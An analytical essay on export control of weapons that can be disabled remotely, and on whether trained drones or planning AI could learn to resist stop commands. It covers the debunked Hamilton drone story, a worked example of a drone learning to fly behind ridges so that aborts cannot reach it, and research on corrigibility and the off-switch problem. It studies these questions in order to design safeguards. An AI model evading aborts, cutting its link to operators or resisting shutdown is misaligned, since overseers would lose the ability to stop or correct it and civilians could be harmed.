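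The simplest way for an exporting state to deny a buyer a weapon is to withhold delivery. The United States removed Türkiye from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, and kept the aircraft it had built for Türkiye.

Allies drew different conclusions from the debate. Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability as a reason to hesitate over the F-35, and Canada ordered a review of its purchase. Denmark had perhaps the most reason to worry, given Trump's demands for Greenland, and the chairman of its parliament's defence committee publicly regretted choosing the aircraft. Yet in October 2025 the Danish government decided to buy 16 more. It may have judged that dependence on the United States was tolerable, or that it was already too dependent for 16 more aircraft to make much difference.

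An F-35 pilot can fly with old data and compensate for some of its gaps. An autonomous drone has no pilot, so old data or a missing correction could affect it more.

### A weapon that its owner can't inspect

Anti-tamper protection makes denials like these hard to verify. In an exported weapon, it blocks the buyer's engineers much as it blocks an enemy's. They can't read the software if it is encrypted, and a requirement for the exporter's signature would stop them from correcting a fault or adding a missile of their own. Opening a sealed unit may erase its keys, so that only the exporter can restore the weapon.

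The buyer therefore can't look inside for a hidden command, and the exporter can't easily prove there isn't one without revealing the secrets the protection is meant to keep. Testing from outside doesn't help much. If the command were a secret 64-bit number, a buyer trying a million values a second would need nearly 600,000 years to try them all.

Governments have argued about this for as long as the F-35 has existed. In 2006 Britain threatened to abandon the aircraft unless it got enough access to the technology to operate and maintain the jets independently, and it reached an agreement with the United States that December. In 2009 an American official told Reuters that no partner country would receive the source code. Israel negotiated unusual freedom to add its own systems, which suggests that the limits depend on bargaining as well as engineering.

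An exporter could let cleared inspectors from the buyer's country read the code in a secure building. Britain had a similar arrangement for telephone network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, but the inspectors had trouble confirming that the equipment ran the code they had read. For a weapon, the buyer's inspectors would also have to watch the exporter build the final software and check that each delivered weapon contained the same version. This would be slow, and they would have to repeat it with every update.

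The buyer can protect itself more easily by controlling how commands reach the weapon. If the buyer generates the command keys, and the only radio receiver is a simple unit its engineers can examine, an outsider has far fewer ways to send a disabling command. The exporter can keep the target-tracking software secret without controlling the receiver. But the buyer would still have to rule out triggers that don't need a radio, such as a date or location written into the software.

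The United States thus requires its AI suppliers to give it an assurance that it does not fully give to the foreign buyers of its weapons. NSPM-11 does not cover those buyers.

### Should an outsider have a stop control?

The best argument for outside control is that weapons may still work long after the reasons for supplying them have gone. The United States gave Afghan fighters shoulder-fired Stinger missiles in the 1980s and later spent years trying to buy back the unused ones because it feared terrorists would use them against airliners. Guidelines from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of arms-exporting states, favour launch controls in newly designed missiles of this kind, as long as the controls do not make the missiles less effective for the lawful user.

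One such control would be a key that expires unless somebody renews it. Suppose each munition's key lasts 30 days and an army staggers the renewals evenly. A stolen munition would work for another 15 days on average. But if an enemy cut off all renewals at the start of a war, half the army's munitions would stop working within 15 days and all within 30. With a 180-day key, only a sixth would stop working within 30 days, but a stolen munition would work for another 90 days on average.

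The argument against outside control is strongest in a long war, when the exporter's interests may change. A new government in the exporting country may want a ceasefire that the buyer does not. An enemy that can't jam the buyer's drones could instead threaten the exporter, or offer it a trade deal, to get them disabled.

Outside control also gives attackers another place to look for the keys. If a manufacturer used the same disabling key for all the drones it had sold to ten countries, a thief who stole it could disarm all ten countries' drones. The buyers could do nothing to prevent the theft, because the key would be stored on computers in another country. Separate keys for each country would limit the damage, though a spy inside the manufacturer might still get them all.

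Most of the benefits do not require foreign control. The buyer's own headquarters can renew the keys and refuse to renew them for munitions that thieves or enemy soldiers have taken. This deals with capture, and with diversion by anyone other than the buyer, while preserving the buyer's sovereignty. The exporter needs its own control only if it doesn't trust the buyer.

If the buyer starts using its weapons against civilians, the exporter can stop sending parts and ammunition, but this may take months to have an effect and doesn't affect munitions already in the depot. A disabling command would work at once and might save many lives, but the buyer would have to accept that another government could disarm it in the middle of a war. Some governments have accepted something close to this when the terms were open. From 1959 to 1963, British crews operated American Thor nuclear missiles under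 an arrangement that required one key from a British officer and another from an American. For conventional weapons, most buyers with a choice of supplier would probably refuse. An exporter that hid the command to make the sale would risk losing its other customers when one of them found it.

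## Could a learning system come to resist a stop command?

Engineers specified all the protection described so far, from tamper sensors to command keys. A system that learns by trial and error might also learn to protect itself in ways that nobody specified, because being stopped lowered its score in training. Engineers can find specified protection in a design document, test it and make it yield to a valid abort. Learned self-protection would be hidden among the millions of numbers in a neural network, and the system's developers might not know it was there.

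### The drone that never killed its operator

The best-known example is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told at a London conference in May 2023. The conference report, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, describes a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each attack, and when the operator refused some of them, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

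None of this happened, even in a simulation. Hamilton told the conference's organiser, the Royal Aeronautical Society, that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The society added a correction to its website on June 2, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation. The War Zone cautioned that the headquarters press office might not know about an obscure virtual test, but Hamilton said "we've never run that experiment" and that the Air Force wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

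The story's plausibility depends on whether the drone needed a "go" from the operator for each attack, which the story leaves out. If it did, killing the operator would have ended its chances of scoring. Killing the operator helps only if the drone may attack unless told not to, as in the veto designs described earlier. Similarly, destroying the tower gains the drone nothing if it holds fire by default when it loses the link.

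### How a score could teach resistance

The general argument has five premises:

1. Training rewards the system for completing missions, and perhaps for surviving them.
2. Operators sometimes stop it during training, and a stopped mission scores less.
3. The system can do something that makes a stop less likely to arrive or to work.
4. The system tries this often enough for training to reinforce it, or can work out the benefit by planning.
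5. Neither the scoring nor the design removes the gain.

If all five hold, training will tend to produce a system that avoids being stopped, even if it has no survival instinct. A loitering munition destroys itself when it succeeds, so it may gain nothing from surviving, but it can still gain from avoiding an abort until it hits its target. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who made an early version of this argument in 2008, called such drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *The Veto Variable*).

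A system could resist a stop command in much less dramatic ways than killing its operator. Suppose a drone in training earns 10 points for each target it destroys, and the operator aborts one attack in five. If all the remaining attacks succeed, the drone averages 8 points per attack. Now suppose it sometimes approaches behind a ridge, where it loses the link to the operator, and its default is to continue the attack when that happens. The operator can't abort those attacks, so they average 10 points, and training reinforces flying behind ridges. A tester might notice only that the drone uses terrain well, and miss that this prevents the operator from stopping it.

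The trainers could remove this gain by scoring the drone on whether it did what the operator wanted, instead of on what it destroyed. If a strike that the operator had tried to abort scored −5 instead of +10, the ridge route would average 7 points, fewer than the open route. This is easy in a simulation, because the trainers control the operator and know about every abort, including those that never reach the drone. The trainers in Hamilton's story penalised only one way of avoiding the operator's refusals, so the drone was free to find another.

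Rewarding the drone for aborted missions is harder to get right. If a successful attack earns 10 points and unstopped attacks succeed 70 percent of the time, an unstopped attack earns 7 points on average. A drone that also got 10 points for being aborted could gain by provoking aborts, perhaps by drifting towards friendly troops. If an abort earned 7 points, the drone would gain nothing by provoking or avoiding one, but it would also have no reason to keep its abort receiver working.

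*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, proposes changing how the system learns. With some limits on how often people interrupt, certain learning methods arrive at the same behaviour they would have learned without interruptions. Aborts during training would then not teach a drone to avoid aborts, though this may not help with a system that can plan ahead and work out what it would lose from an abort.

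*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward score can guarantee that a system will accept shutdown and correction in every setting the paper considers. It proposes several scores in strict order of priority, so that the system uses its task score only to choose among actions the safety scores allow. In a weapon, no number of destroyed targets would then make up for ignoring an abort command.

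Some philosophers think the general argument is weaker than it looks. Clark reports that Dmitri Gallow examined agents with randomly selected desires and concluded that "we should not give better than even odds" to their making choices that promote their own survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that something that helps with one goal may not help with all of them together. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat whatever it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. A machine could likewise prefer to attack in general but to stop when ordered.

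These objections have less force for a weapon than for a general-purpose AI system. Nobody selects a weapon's goals at random, and a munition scored only on targets destroyed has no competing goal that would make it obey. Thorstad also mainly disputes whether AI systems would resist shutdown when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe, whereas a munition only has to avoid one abort to kill the people on a bus. But Thorstad's dog example does suggest a remedy, which is to include stop commands in training and reward obeying them.

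### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. U may be negative, and the robot doesn't know its value. The robot has three choices:

- It can act without giving the human a chance to stop it, which yields U.
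- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, by announcing the action and letting the human decide. This yields U if the human allows the action and 0 if not.

A human who judges correctly allows the action only when U is positive, so deferring yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. Writing E for the average over the robot's uncertainty,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. Deferring is at least as good because the human removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones.

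For example, suppose a strike is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Acting yields 0 on average, and so does switching off. Deferring yields +10 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 5.

The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of being worth +10, acting yields 8 and deferring yields 9. Acting becomes the better choice if the human, whatever is at stake, judges wrongly more than one time in ten. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring and loses if the human ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

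Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what its operator wants, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty reduces the value the robot can produce, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

The result also assumes that the robot is already trying to maximise the human's utility, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls "a difficult open problem". It does not apply to a drone that scores points for missile sites, because an abort gives the drone no information about how to score. *Corrigibility Transformation* therefore proposes modifying whatever goal a system has so that the system accepts shutdown.

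Even a robot with the right goal may resist a stop command if it knows something the human doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly assumes that the human knows the utility U and the robot does not, but in combat the weapon may have the better view. For example, a munition's camera might show that the bus beside the target truck is empty, while jamming has frozen the operator's video on an earlier picture with passengers. If the operator sends an abort, a munition with the right goal would have a reason to ignore it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that such private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. The munition could also be wrong about the bus, which is a good reason not to let it decide.

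### When some of the stops are forged

In war, some stop commands may come from the enemy. Suppose the enemy can forge a convincing stop in a share s of cases. When the strike would have been worth −10, a forged stop does no harm, since the human would have stopped it anyway. When the strike would have been worth +10, the forgery loses it. In the equal-chance example, deferring now yields

½ × 10 × (1 − s) = 5(1 − s)

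The advantage over acting falls steadily as forgery becomes easier, but it disappears only if the enemy can forge a stop every time. A more confident machine has much less room:

| Chance the strike is worth +10 rather than −10 | Acting | Deferring, no forgeries | Deferring, 20% forged | Share of forgeries at which acting is as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 | 100% |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 5.6 | 43% |
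| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7.2 | 11% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 1% |

In the 90 percent row, an enemy who can forge a fifth of stop commands makes deferring worse than acting. Command authentication that blocks nearly all of those forgeries raises the value of deferring from 7.2 to almost 9. Deferring is then once again better than acting, so secure commands give a machine that reasons this way a reason to obey.

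Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point about accidents. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the stop would carry no information about U, so deferring could never beat the better of acting and switching off. A forged stop carries no information about U either.

In the table, a wrong strike is as bad as a valid one is good. If it is instead 20 times as bad, as in the earlier calculation about lost links, and the strike has a 4 percent chance of being wrong, deferring is better until the enemy can forge about 83 percent of stops. Where civilians are at risk, designers should therefore tolerate many false stops before they consider making a weapon harder to call off.

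The designers, not the munition, should do this calculation, though. A munition that estimated s itself might calculate during a heavy cyber attack that most stops were probably false, and ignore a real one. It is safer to build it to obey every command that passes the authentication check.

### Do weapons have anything to gain?

Most of the weapons described earlier don't pursue a score while they are flying. Russia's Molniya follows a patch of contrast on a screen. A program that recognises trucks was typically trained on labelled pictures, with no abort commands in the training. When an operator sends an abort command, ordinary code handles it. Such a weapon may fail to stop because of jamming or a fault, but not because it has learned to avoid stopping.

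This reply is weaker for a system trained by trial and error, even if it stops learning before deployment. The drone that learned to fly behind ridges would keep doing so after its software was frozen.

Designers can also put a cut-off outside the learned part of the system. The War Zone suggested that a separate kill switch, or a mechanism to shut off the drone's weapons or engine directly, might have prevented the outcome Hamilton described. It also asked why the trainers deducted points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible, for example with a geographic limit. The simple stop circuit described earlier, with its own receiver and battery, would work whatever the neural network had learned, as long as the network could not control the circuit.

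But the network still steers the aircraft, and a radio cut-off doesn't work behind a ridge. One solution is for the circuit to disarm the warhead unless it has recently received a valid signal. A drone that lost the link in training would then lose its points, so it would learn to stay in contact. The drawback is that an enemy could also disarm the warhead by jamming the signal.

AI agents that plan missions are a stronger worry. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to make the most advanced AI models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", though it doesn't order anyone to put them in weapons. Even if every drone had a hardware cut-off, a model that only planned missions could still make aborts less likely, for instance by scheduling attacks for times when the satellite link was poor. It might do so because those missions had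 the highest completion rate, and the officer who approved the schedule might never learn why it chose those times.

Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show that they would do so when the stakes were catastrophic.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be both controllable and steerable, and defines steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" to pursue given objectives. Steerability is more relevant to learned resistance, because controllability relies on corrective action, which comes too late if the system has already prevented the order from reaching it.

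The Pentagon's published testing rules leave out the systems most likely to have this problem. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, focusing on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method in Hamilton's story, until test procedures for them mature. The manual does require testers to characterise emergent behaviour as a system learns. It also warns that repeated training on the same data can produce different models, so a good test result for one version may not hold for the next.

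Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Retraining a network might change its weights but not its algorithm, and a programme could argue that this is not a substantial change.

Testers could look for learned resistance fairly cheaply in simulation. They could train one group of drones with an operator who often aborts and another with an operator who never does, then count how often each group loses its link on the same missions. If the drones trained with aborts lost contact much more often, that would be good evidence that training had taught them to avoid the operator. Each group would need several drones because training runs vary. The test could find only the forms of avoidance that the simulation made possible, so a simulator without hills could not show whether drones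 learn to break contact by flying behind them.
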